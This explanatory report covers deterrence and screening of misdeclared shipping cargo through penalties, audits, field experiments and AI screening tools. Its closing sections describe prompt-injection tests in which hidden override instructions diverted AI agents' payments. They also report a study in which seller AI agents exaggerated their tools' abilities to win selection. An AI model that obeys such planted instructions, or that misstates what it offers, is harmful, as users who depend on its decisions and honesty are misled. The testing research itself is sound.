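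Either many inspections with a small penalty or few inspections with a large one can meet the threshold. In an example with 100,000 honest containers, a lie saves $1,000 and inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest shippers they check. With a $15,000 penalty, deterrence requires 6,250 inspections, which lead to about 63 false accusations and cost innocent shippers about $940,000 in total. With a $100,000 penalty, it requires about 990 inspections, which lead to about ten false accusations and cost $990,000. The totals are similar, but the larger penalty falls on ten firms instead of 63, and a small firm that could survive a wrongful $15,000 penalty might not survive a $100,000 one.

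For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm to the accused grows faster than the penalty. They find that a company that doesn't bear this harm prefers the largest penalty allowed and few inspections, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers more inspections and a smaller penalty. Carriers have much the same incentives as the company, since they pay for inspections but honest shippers bear the harm of false accusations.

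Published penalties also apply to honest mistakes. Maersk defines a misdeclaration as an "incorrect, incomplete, or false declaration", and TS Lines includes omissions of any kind. A carrier that had to prove intent would rarely succeed, and liars would all claim to have made a mistake. But such rules can discourage honest corrections. ZIM advises customers to avoid extra costs by not switching cargo between dangerous and non-dangerous after booking. If a clerk finds an error after booking, and there is a 1% chance of detection and a $15,000 penalty, staying silent costs the clerk's firm $150 on average. If a correction costs more than that, the firm saves money by leaving the false label in place. Carriers should charge little or nothing for corrections that arrive before anyone has started to check.

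### Shippers who can't pay and clerks who don't calculate

The threshold formula assumes that a shipper who is caught will pay the full penalty. A trading company with $2,000 in the bank can lose only $2,000, so a lie worth $1,000 is profitable until inspectors catch a third of such lies, even if the official penalty is $100,000. The same limit makes liability for fires a weaker deterrent. If one false label in 200,000 leads to a $100 million fire, a company that could pay for the damage would face an average cost of $500 per lie. For a company with $50,000, the average cost is 25 cents.

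Audits also deter such shippers last. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people differ in how much they would lose, a single audit rate deters those with the most to lose, and raising it enough to deter the rest may cost more than it is worth. The best available policy can therefore leave some faking. Maersk partly addresses this by holding the consignee responsible as well as the shipper, since the consignee wants the cargo and is easier to find. Another approach is to collect the money in advance, as with a warrant.

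An AI agent usually can't fine a supplier, but it can stop buying from them. If a supplier would gain $10 from a false voltage rating and expects $200 of future profit from the customer, *F* is $200 and the agent needs to catch about 5% of false ratings. If the supplier can come back under another name, *F* is close to zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so the agent has to check every claim. If the checks also miss some false ratings, even checking every claim won't deter that supplier. An agent should therefore be much stricter with a supplier whose web domain is a week old than with one that has a long record to lose.

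A penalty also deters less when a lie is hard to trace to its author. If inspectors stop a false shipment but can prove who wrote the label only one time in five, the expected penalty falls from $15,000 to $3,000, and the threshold for a $1,000 lie rises from 6.25% to 25%. Signed declarations help keep the threshold down by making the author easier to identify.

Penalties can reduce careless errors even if clerks don't weigh them, because employers can when deciding whether to pay for training. Suppose training costs $2 per declaration and halves an error rate of 2%. With a $15,000 penalty per detected error, training pays for itself if inspectors catch at least about 1.3% of errors, well below the 6.25% detection rate needed to deter a lie that gains $1,000. Moderate inspection may therefore improve careful firms' paperwork while deliberate lies remain profitable.

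Shippers respond to the inspection rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, when a lender conceals its audit rate, the amount of faking it deters depends on what applicants guess the rate to be. Similarly, a carrier that inspects 7% of containers gains little deterrence if its customers believe it inspects 1%. Field experiments can test how closely people's behaviour follows the audit rate in practice.

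## Field experiments on audits of self-reports

The National Cargo Bureau couldn't tell whether inspections had made American exporters more careful, because nobody had chosen at random which shippers to inspect. Some researchers have been able to assign checks at random to taxpayers, factories and market traders. If the groups in such an experiment later differ greatly in honesty, the checks probably caused the difference.

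### Danish taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Half of them, chosen at random, were thoroughly audited, and the rest were deliberately not audited. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

The tax authority has a second source for much of the income on a return. An employer, for example, reports the wages it pays, so an official can compare the two figures. For other income, such as a self-employed plumber's cash takings, the authority may have only the taxpayer's report. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The overall evasion rate was modest because third parties reported most income.

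The audits and the letters had significant effects on self-reported income the next year, but neither had any effect on income that third parties reported. This fits the deterrence threshold. Someone who hides wages is almost certain to be found out, so a threat adds nothing, but the chance of detection for self-reported income is low enough for a letter to matter. The letters' effect also shows that people respond to the audit rate they expect, since a letter can change behaviour before any audit.

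The researchers assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting. People who earn wages may differ from people who run businesses, and payslips are easier to copy correctly than a year of receipts, so some of the gap could be carelessness. A letter might also prompt a disorganised filer to look for missing invoices. But Kleven and colleagues also found more evasion of self-reported income where the marginal tax rate was higher, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. That effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance. Shippers may likewise respond to a higher dangerous-goods surcharge mostly by legal means, such as repacking small batteries to qualify for an exemption.

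### The value of a second report

For cargo, the closest equivalent to an employer's report is a document that someone other than the shipper wrote for another purpose, such as the manufacturer's invoice or the buyer's order. Comparing documents is much cheaper than opening containers, so a carrier could do it for every booking. With a $15,000 penalty, this comparison alone would deter a lie worth $1,000, even if it exposed only one lie in ten.

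The second report has to come from someone who doesn't gain from the same lie. An employer usually has little reason to understate wages, because wages are a business cost that reduces its own tax. But a buyer who pays the freight bill saves money if the shipper hides the batteries. A forwarder's booking request is no use as a second report if the forwarder copied the description from the shipper.

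People can also shift their misreporting to whatever the second report doesn't cover. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) cites a study of Ecuador by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal. They found that when the tax authority got better information on firms' revenues, firms raised their cost estimates to match and paid the same total tax. A carrier that compares descriptions but not quantities could have the same problem.

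### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports them to the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

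For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that did no such audits themselves repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

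The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that airborne dust was within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but the colleges found it over the limit at 59%. Most of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

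| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same data allow a rough estimate of each system's sensitivity, the share of violations its auditors caught. At plants that hired their own auditors, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The auditors wrongly passed 29% of all readings, so they caught about a third of the violations (15/44). By the same calculation, assigned auditors caught about 86%.

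Advance notice of audits could explain part of the gap without any false reporting. Plants could run their filters harder on the day of the visit, which would make a low reading accurate but unrepresentative. But both groups of plants had advance notice, so this doesn't explain why assigned auditors reported so many more violations. It is also hard to see how so many plants could have adjusted their filters to get readings just below the limit.

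Some of the false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The colleges found more very low dust levels than the auditors had reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure a very clean chimney. So some auditors may have reported false readings to help their clients and others to save themselves work, and rechecks can expose both.

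The improvement wasn't due to better auditors either. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the two years, firms doing so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the numbers. If auditors are rechecked but not randomly assigned, they can still win business through a reputation for leniency.

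### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the overall difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

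The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cut pollution, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Accurate reports of misdeclared cargo would likewise change little if carriers ignored all but the worst cases.

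Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". Their data also cover only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When an attestation is another self-reported label

An auditor in Gujarat who wanted a plant's business the next year had a stake in how the regulator treated that plant. When a party chooses and pays its own verifier, the verifier's attestation is therefore a second self-reported label and should be given little more weight than the first.

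A shipper who chooses the verifier can mislead a carrier even when every verifier is honest. Suppose a laboratory test wrongly passes one in five batches of dangerous charcoal, and the errors are independent. A shipper who sends samples of a dangerous batch to five laboratories has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one passing certificate, and can show the carrier that certificate while withholding the failures. The carrier could prevent this by choosing the laboratory itself, or by having laboratories send it every result directly.

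Reputation can instead push a verifier toward accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more where a few large firms dominate. They doubt that reputation is enough without oversight, given the record of American credit rating agencies and corporate auditors before the financial crisis. It clearly wasn't enough in Gujarat, where auditors falsely passed 29% of readings.

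An agent choosing a software tool could apply this by giving a security certificate more weight if the marketplace picked the reviewer and paid them a fee that didn't depend on the result. The marketplace could also have a second reviewer repeat a random fifth of the reviews. Rechecking reviewers is efficient because each one handles many tools, so a few rechecks provide evidence about every certificate that reviewer has issued.

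### Predictable inspections in Chilean fish markets

When inspectors follow a timetable, it is easy to cheat on the other days. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested how much this matters during Chile's September 2015 ban on selling hake, an overfished species. The traders don't file declarations, so the experiment is about the timing of inspections rather than written labels. But a trader who hides hake in a cool box behind the stall has much the same aim as a shipper who hides batteries behind a row of spanners.

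The traders move between street markets in fixed groups, selling in different neighbourhoods on different weekdays. Of 106 groups, the researchers randomly assigned 83 to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and the other 44 on unpredictable days. Separately, 34 of the 83 groups got several visits a week and 49 got one. A trader caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales that inspectors missed, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

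Inspections reduced illegal fish sales but did not end them. Regular visits became less effective as traders learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Unpredictable visits worked better, and one visit a week worked better than several. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that each visit also taught traders how inspectors searched, so traders who were visited more often learned sooner how to hide the fish.

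In terms of the cargo example, more inspections made each one less sensitive. If a carrier raises its inspection rate from 10% to 20%, but shippers learn where inspectors look and sensitivity drops from 80% to 30%, the chance of catching a lie falls from 8% to 6%. That is just below the 6.25% needed to deter a lie worth $1,000 when the penalty is $15,000. The carrier could avoid this by varying where inspectors look as well as when, for example by fully unloading a few containers.

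The finding about frequency may not hold beyond the one-month ban. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent visits do worse for a while, then better again once traders have learned all the tricks. A carrier that has inspected the same shippers for years is probably closer to that later stage. Their model also gives a reason to make inspections predictable. If there are too few inspectors to deter cheating everywhere, concentrating them in one market at least deters it there. A carrier that can inspect only 4% of containers might similarly do better to inspect 8% on its riskiest route, if shippers can't easily switch routes.

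The researchers also tried reducing demand with letters, flyers and posters asking residents to respect the ban. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated that this campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The government chose to expand the campaign, which was easier to run.

### Ports and software agents

All three experiments involved people the authorities could find again and punish. The Danish tax authority knows who its taxpayers are, and Chilean traders pay for their pitches six months at a time. In the year before the Gujarat study, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about one plant in ten. A large exporter that ships every week could also be found and punished. Threat letters would probably have little effect on a trading company that may not exist next year, or on the owner of a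 software agent with a week-old domain.

A second report can help even where nobody can impose a penalty, because an agent that finds a mismatch can refuse the deal before any harm occurs. But the tax authority gets its second report from an employer, which has a registered business and its own obligations. Anyone who can create an agent under a new name can also create ten others to vouch for it. An agent should therefore count ten endorsements from unknown sources as one at most, and look for a record that the supplier couldn't have produced, such as a manufacturer's own data sheet for a part.

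Even a reform as effective as Gujarat's would leave about ten misdeclared containers on a ship that would otherwise carry 50.

Software agents may also learn to evade checks faster than the fish traders did, because they can deal with the same customer thousands of times a day. If a buyer's agent always sends its test requests from the same address at the start of the month, a dishonest service can recognise them and do good work only on those. The tests should arrive at random times and look like ordinary requests, as the researchers' shoppers looked like ordinary customers.

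## AI systems that screen cargo declarations

Software can read every booking, including those for the large majority of containers that inspectors cannot open. In September 2025 the World Shipping Council launched the Cargo Safety Program, which screens bookings for false declarations before loading. Carriers with more than 70% of the world's container capacity had joined by the launch, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Misdeclared and Dangerous Goods in Containers* (2025). Daily FT's *Fires at sea hit decade high as industry flags misdeclared cargo risks* (2026) puts the share at more than 75% by tonnage.

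The National Cargo Bureau runs the software, which extends its older tool, Hazcheck Detect. That tool was already processing more than 10 million bookings a month, according to the World Shipping Council's *Cargo Safety Program*. Carriers want a shared system because they carry each other's containers. Brown, in *World Shipping Council*, calls vessels "only as safe as the weakest link" because a line that screens carefully can still end up carrying another line's undeclared batteries.

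### From booking to inspection

The World Shipping Council's call for bids, *Dangerous Goods Tool for Cargo Screening and Inspections* (2023), describes the screening process, though details may have changed since. The carrier sends the booking to a shared tool and runs its own checks at the same time. The tool compares the cargo description with a library of keywords that carriers build from inspection results, accident reports and insurers' warnings. A match can mean that declared dangerous goods have the wrong entry, or that a booking with no declared hazard may contain one. The design also calls for "fuzzy" matching, which can recognise misspellings such as "lithum batery".

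The tool also looks for bookings that don't make sense. It tries to confirm that the documents are authentic and the customer is who it claims to be, and it checks whether the named manufacturer or exporting country normally produces the declared goods. Brown describes new AI models that look for misdeclared weights and for cargo that is unusual for the port it ships from.

Carrier staff then review the alerts. Some carriers question the shipper first, while others may go straight to an inspection. An approved company inspects the container, in person or remotely, and verifies 18 items, including the seal, the packing and whether the shipper has declared all dangerous goods. The carrier and the tool's operator receive the results, which can lead to new keywords or the shipper's suspension from a list of verified shippers.

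Under the 2023 design, the carrier must notify the shipper before an inspection. This gives an honest shipper a chance to correct the papers, but it also gives a dishonest one time to prepare an excuse. If the container has already reached the terminal, however, the batteries will still be inside.

### Thousands of prevented incidents

In one of the programme's successes, the screening tool flagged the "hand tools" booking, and the shipment turned out to be tools powered by lithium-ion batteries, according to the World Shipping Council's *Misdeclared dangerous goods remain a persistent threat to shipping and supply chains* (2026). The goods really were tools, but the label left out the batteries. The council doesn't say what triggered the alert, whether the batteries were small enough for an exemption, or whether the shipper meant to hide them.

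The council calls this one of "thousands of incidents" that the programme has prevented. These can't all be fires, since the same statement cites the insurer Allianz's figure of one container ship fire every 17 days, or about 21 a year. Most are presumably labels that carriers corrected or bookings that they stopped, and nearly all of those containers would have arrived without burning. Catching them is still useful, because nobody knows in advance which one will burn.

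The thousands the programme caught are also few compared with the likely total. The National Cargo Bureau's estimate of 135,000 seriously misdeclared containers a year implies about 76,000 in nine months on carriers with three-quarters of the world's capacity. If the programme caught 5,000 of them, that would be about 7%. This figure is very rough, because the bureau's estimate is based on four containers and leaves out undeclared dangerous goods, and the council may be counting minor errors.

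To judge the tool, outsiders would need its hit rate (the share of alerts that prove correct), its miss rate (the share of false declarations that it passes) and the number of inspections. The council's statement includes none of these. The US regulator may have some of the data, since the 2023 design document says the regulator will require regular reports on how the programme works, including some raw output. Since April 2026, an amendment in the Federal Maritime Commission's *World Shipping Council Agreement* has also let the carriers keep shared databases of incidents. Those databases could show what the programme caught, but they wouldn't provide its miss rate.

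GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that the US Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo works, and had no measurable goals for doing so.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good screening tool produces mostly false alarms when false declarations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bookings (1%) are false, and that the tool flags 80% of the false bookings and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 80 false bookings and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 14% of its 575 alerts are correct. It also misses 20 false bookings.

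The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Change | Alerts | Alerts that are right | False bookings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| Tool flags 95% of false bookings | 590 | 16% | 5 |
| Tool flags 1% of honest bookings | 179 | 45% | 20 |
| Only 0.1% of bookings are false | 508 | 1.6% | 2 |

The hit rate improves a lot with fewer false alarms but hardly at all with better detection of false bookings. A keyword such as "hand tools" is therefore a problem, because most containers declared as hand tools probably do contain them.

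An alert can justify an inspection even when the hit rate is low. If an undetected false label costs the carrier $50,000 on average, as in the earlier example, a 14% chance of one represents an expected loss of about $7,000, far more than the $500 cost of an inspection. The main obstacle is inspection capacity. At these rates, 10 million bookings a month would produce 575,000 alerts, about six times the number of containers that the seven reporting governments inspect in a year.

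Carriers therefore have to dismiss most alerts without opening the container. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of the honest bookings among the 575 alerts, but also 30% of the false bookings because the shipper has a plausible answer. That leaves about 106 containers to inspect, of which 56 are misdeclared. If inspectors find 80% of those, the process catches about 45 of the original 100 false bookings, even though each stage catches at least 70% of the false bookings that reach it (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45).

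The false bookings that the tool misses are also likely to include a higher share of deliberate lies than false bookings overall, because liars avoid words that a keyword search can find. If 60 of 100 false bookings are careless and 40 are deliberate, the tool could flag 80% of them by catching 57 careless ones and 23 deliberate ones. Of the 20 it missed, 17 would be deliberate.

### Learning only from opened containers

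The World Shipping Council claims on its page about the programme that machine learning makes the tool smarter "with every container screened". The tool can learn what normal bookings look like from all of them, but it can learn which ones are false only when somebody checks. The 2023 design provides for inspections after an unresolved alert, an accident or other warning signs in the screening. If the tool passes a false booking and the cargo doesn't burn or leak, nobody corrects the tool.

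Unverified answers could make this worse. If a carrier closes an alert because the shipper says the tools have no batteries, the alert looks like a false alarm in the file, even if the shipper lied. If the developers train the model on such files, it will learn to clear the false descriptions that shippers defend most successfully. Refusing suspicious bookings also keeps the carrier from finding out whether the descriptions were false. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) warns that automatically blocking suspected fraud removes evidence about whether the suspicion was right.

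Insurers have the same problem with claims. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compare two ways of choosing claims to investigate. An insurer can always pick the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent, or it can draw claims at random, with each claim's chance of being selected proportional to its rating. In their simulations, an insurer that always picked the top-rated claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however long it continued, while one that drew at random appeared to learn it.

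They also prove that picking suspicious cases doesn't in itself distort what the model learns. If the model has the right form and the insurer chooses cases using only what it has already observed, the insurer can update the model as if it had picked them at random. The distortion comes from the kinds of cases the insurer never inspects.

For example, suppose a carrier's model estimates that 3% of "hand tools" labels and 0.1% of "furniture" labels are false, but the true rate for furniture is 5%. If the carrier opens only containers labeled as tools, it will never correct its estimate for furniture. If it instead selects containers in proportion to the estimates and opens 300 of 3,000 tools containers each month, it will also open about ten of 3,000 furniture containers. There is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten has a false label. Over six months the chance rises to 95%, and the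 first false label found will start to raise the estimate for furniture.

### Customs records with the answers known

Researchers usually can't count what a screening system misses, because nobody opens the containers it passes. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything. The records showed which declarations were fraudulent, so the researchers could replay several years of trade and see what a system that inspected much less would have caught.

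The simulated customs office started with a month of data and gradually cut its inspection rate from 100% to 10%. Each week a model chose which imports to inspect, and the office retrained it using only the results of those inspections. One version inspected only the imports that the model rated most suspicious or profitable. Another chose a tenth of its inspections at random. The table shows the extra duty each version collected, as a share of the maximum possible from inspecting 10% of imports.

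| Country | Fraudulent imports | Targeted only | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, the random inspections cost nothing overall. In country T, they more than tripled the revenue. The inspections themselves could have brought in only about 1% of that revenue, so almost all the gain came from better targeting afterwards.

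Trade in country T was changing quickly. For one type of goods, the main country of origin changed completely within a few years. The targeted-only system kept selecting familiar importers, and used about 411,000 inspections on just 1,392 of them. A version that used a tenth of its inspections to explore targeted 7,944 importers with the rest. Among the imports that only the targeted-only system chose, 5.9% were fraudulent, compared with 8.2% of all imports.

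How the model represented importers may have contributed. It gave those with the worst fraud records a risk value of 1 and everyone else 0, so an importer who had never been inspected would presumably look as safe as one with a long clean record. One importer in the data made 59 transactions over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected in the simulation. Another fraudulent shipment was then inspected through exploration, and the targeting model caught later ones. The targeted-only system never caught this importer.

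Some of the same researchers later tested what share of inspections should be random. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used data from four countries and a different targeting model. The best share was 20% in one country, 10% in country T, and zero in countries M and N. In the last six months of country T's data, targeting alone found fraud about as often as purely random selection did.

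Because the best share can't be known in advance, Mai and colleagues built a system that adjusts it each week. The system explores more when new declarations look different from recent ones, and it accounts for which shares have worked well so far. Among importers new to country T, it secured 13.2% of the achievable revenue, compared with 1.1% for targeting alone. Even 13.2% is low, so newcomers remain hard to screen.

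*GraphFC* (2023) addresses the shortage of inspection results by also training on declarations that nobody inspected. These declarations can help a model recognise new trading patterns, but they can't show whether an unopened container matched its label.

The importers in the replayed records had already made their choices, under nearly universal inspection, so they couldn't respond to the simulated system. Real importers might lie more at a 10% inspection rate, or learn what the model flags. Customs fraud also often involves declaring too low a value, which may leave different traces than hiding a battery does. The results are good evidence that a model can get stuck on familiar cases, but they don't establish what share of a shipping line's inspections should be random.

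### Testing the filter with random inspections

A carrier can find out whether its targeting works by opening 300 flagged containers and 300 random ones. At the rates in the earlier example, and if inspectors missed nothing, it would expect to find about 42 false declarations among the flagged containers and three among the random ones. If the two numbers were similar, the filter would be no better than chance. The inspectors shouldn't know which containers were flagged, because they might search those harder.

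Measuring the miss rate takes many more inspections. In the example, 9,425 bookings raise no alert, and 20 of them, or about one in 470, are falsely declared. A single carrier would have to open about 1,400 of these containers to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, which is a lot of work for very little information.

The shared programme could manage it more easily. If it has 10 million bookings a month, 1,400 random inspections a month would cover about one in 7,000. Inspectors would find about 36 misses over a year, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about a third. At $500 each, the inspections would cost $8.4 million a year, or seven cents per booking. Inspectors should fully unload at least some of these containers.

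An AI agent that screens suppliers can run the same test more cheaply, by also investigating a few offers that look perfectly normal.

### Evidence the shipper doesn't control

The best way to improve a screening system may be to give it information from sources other than the shipper, such as the cargo's weight measured at the terminal. Weight can help detect batteries declared as pillows, but not batteries declared as "machine parts", which are also heavy.

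Scan images can narrow the search further. According to GAO, US customs compares cargo data with law-enforcement and intelligence records, and scans some containers without opening them. Suppose scans of the 575 flagged bookings look suspicious for 70% of the misdeclared containers and 2% of the correctly declared ones. Scanning would then pick out 56 misdeclared containers and about ten correctly declared ones, raising the share of selected containers that are misdeclared from 14% to 85%. The other 24 misdeclared containers would pass. Scanning is likely to work better for rows of battery packs than for a powdered chemical that looks like other powders.

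Comparing a declaration with another document from the same shipper would help much less with lies than with careless mistakes, since someone who makes an error on one form may well get it right on another. Checking whether the named manufacturer normally makes the declared goods is stronger because it uses outside knowledge, but the shipper still chooses which manufacturer to name, so this check is also better at catching mistakes than lies.

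A sensor doesn't depend on the declaration. A temperature sensor could warn a crew that a container of charcoal was heating up, even if the cargo had been declared as "coconut pellets". The warning would come too late to change where the container was loaded, but perhaps early enough for the crew to cool it.

A shipper's history is useful if other people recorded it and could have noticed a lie. The 2023 design lets a carrier propose shippers for the verified list if they have caused no serious incident in the past two years. But if one false label in 200,000 starts a fire, a shipper who sends 100 mislabelled containers a year has a 99.9% chance of going two years without a fire. The design also doesn't require two years in business, so a new company could qualify with hardly any record. The number of random inspections a shipper has passed would be much better evidence. Other carriers can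 object to a listing, but only if they know of an incident or a failed inspection.

### Shippers who learn the filter

Screening software has to keep up with two kinds of change, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* calls natural drift and adversarial drift. Natural drift includes honest sellers' new products and trade names, such as new names for charcoal. Adding these words to the keyword library handles most of it, because honest sellers have no reason to avoid them. Adversarial drift happens when people change their behaviour to escape detection, so each new keyword gives them a reason to find another description.

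*FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system for online shopping that is already in use and tries to keep pace with such changes. It combines several fraud indicators and keeps adjusting their weights, gradually discounting older evidence. Its developers report lower losses with the adjustments than without them. An online shop has an advantage over a carrier because it may soon hear from a customer whose card was misused, while a carrier may never hear about a false label that caused no harm.

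Kim and colleagues also worried that importers might work out how the model chooses what to inspect. They designed a version that switches to random exploration when the model's recent results are poor, since a sudden drop could mean someone has learned to evade it. In country T, this did about as well as making a tenth of inspections random. But the researchers were working with fixed records, so they couldn't test it against importers who adapt.

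If one carrier refuses a shipper's "lithium scrap", a shared filter makes it harder for the shipper to use the same description with another carrier. The shipper can still go to a line outside the programme, and that line's containers may end up on a member's ship. A description that gets past the shared filter at one carrier will also probably get past it at all of them, so carriers' own separate checks are worth keeping, especially if they use different data.

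A shipper can also probe the filter by submitting several versions of a booking and cancelling the ones that raise questions. Carriers can make this harder by treating repeated cancellations as a warning sign, questioning a few ordinary bookings at random, and not revealing which word caused an alert. But an honest clerk needs to know what was wrong with a booking to fix it. As a compromise, carriers can publish general guidance on declaring batteries and ask a flagged shipper an open question, such as what powers the tools, without mentioning the keyword.

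## Tests of AI agents given false claims

An AI agent that shops or delegates work for a user often has to decide by itself whether to believe a label, whereas cargo-screening software raises an alert and leaves the decision to a carrier's staff. Most tests of such agents use simulated markets, where researchers know which claims are false and can count how often a false claim changes the agent's choice.

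### Fake awards and invented reviews

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft released as open-source software. One language-model agent acts for each customer and another for each business. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The order succeeds only if it includes every dish and amenity the customer wanted, and a lower price makes it better.

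To test manipulation, the researchers wrote misleading text into business descriptions. Three versions contained false claims: fake awards and certificates in one, invented reviews and customer numbers in another, and food-poisoning scares about rivals in the third. Two others contained hidden instructions to the customers' agents. The basic one told them always to choose the restaurant. The strong one posed as an emergency override and also falsely claimed that health inspectors had closed a rival.

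| Customer's agent | False factual claims | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and reviews won extra payments | All payments went to the manipulator |
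| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The paper and Microsoft's website summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, differ on some details. The summary names Sonnet 4 as the model that resisted every attack. One of its captions also describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, which contradicts the paper. Both report that hidden instructions did more damage than false facts.

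However, the models that resisted the false facts may not have recognised them as false. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, so an agent could ignore all awards and still make the best choice. The researchers didn't include businesses with genuine awards, which might have shown whether any agent could tell real awards from fake ones. The agents also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so the descriptions had little chance to influence them.

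No restaurant in this test falsely claimed to have the outdoor seating that a customer had asked for. Such a claim would have been closer to the "hand tools" label, which misstates the fact that the planner's decision depends on.

The same team, Huang, Payne and colleagues, later tested stranger claims in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, using a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each. The buyer, played by GPT-5, uses tactics that a model generated from Wikipedia articles, such as citing a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that limits the price to $2. Many of the tactics are odd role-play instead of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money as the seller in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues write that these tactics "consistently compromised" even frontier models, which overstates a failure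 rate of 0.5%. Still, GPT-5 never lost money in 1,000 negotiations without the tactics, and an agent that makes thousands of purchases would fail many times at that rate.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The tests on newer ones use different markets.

### Claims that the buyer depends on

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested claims relevant to an agent's choice of tool. The researchers took 20 real software tools from an online store, ten advertised as providing Amazon data and ten as providing Instagram data. A buyer's agent received a question, such as what a product's bestseller rank was, read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, and picked a tool. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew which tools could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the 360 questions, while four of the ten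 could answer none.

The buyers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool had a seller's agent, which saw a sample of the tool's real output, the rival tools' descriptions and everyone's sales. The agent could rewrite its tool's description before each of 19 rounds. Its only objective was to get the tool selected more often, and its instructions didn't mention honesty.

All five models that played the sellers began to advertise data that their tools didn't reliably return. Four exaggerated only mildly, which did buyers little harm. In the 16 markets with those four models, the buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level. It rose in 11 of the markets because more detailed descriptions helped buyers choose among the good tools. The useless tools still won almost no business.

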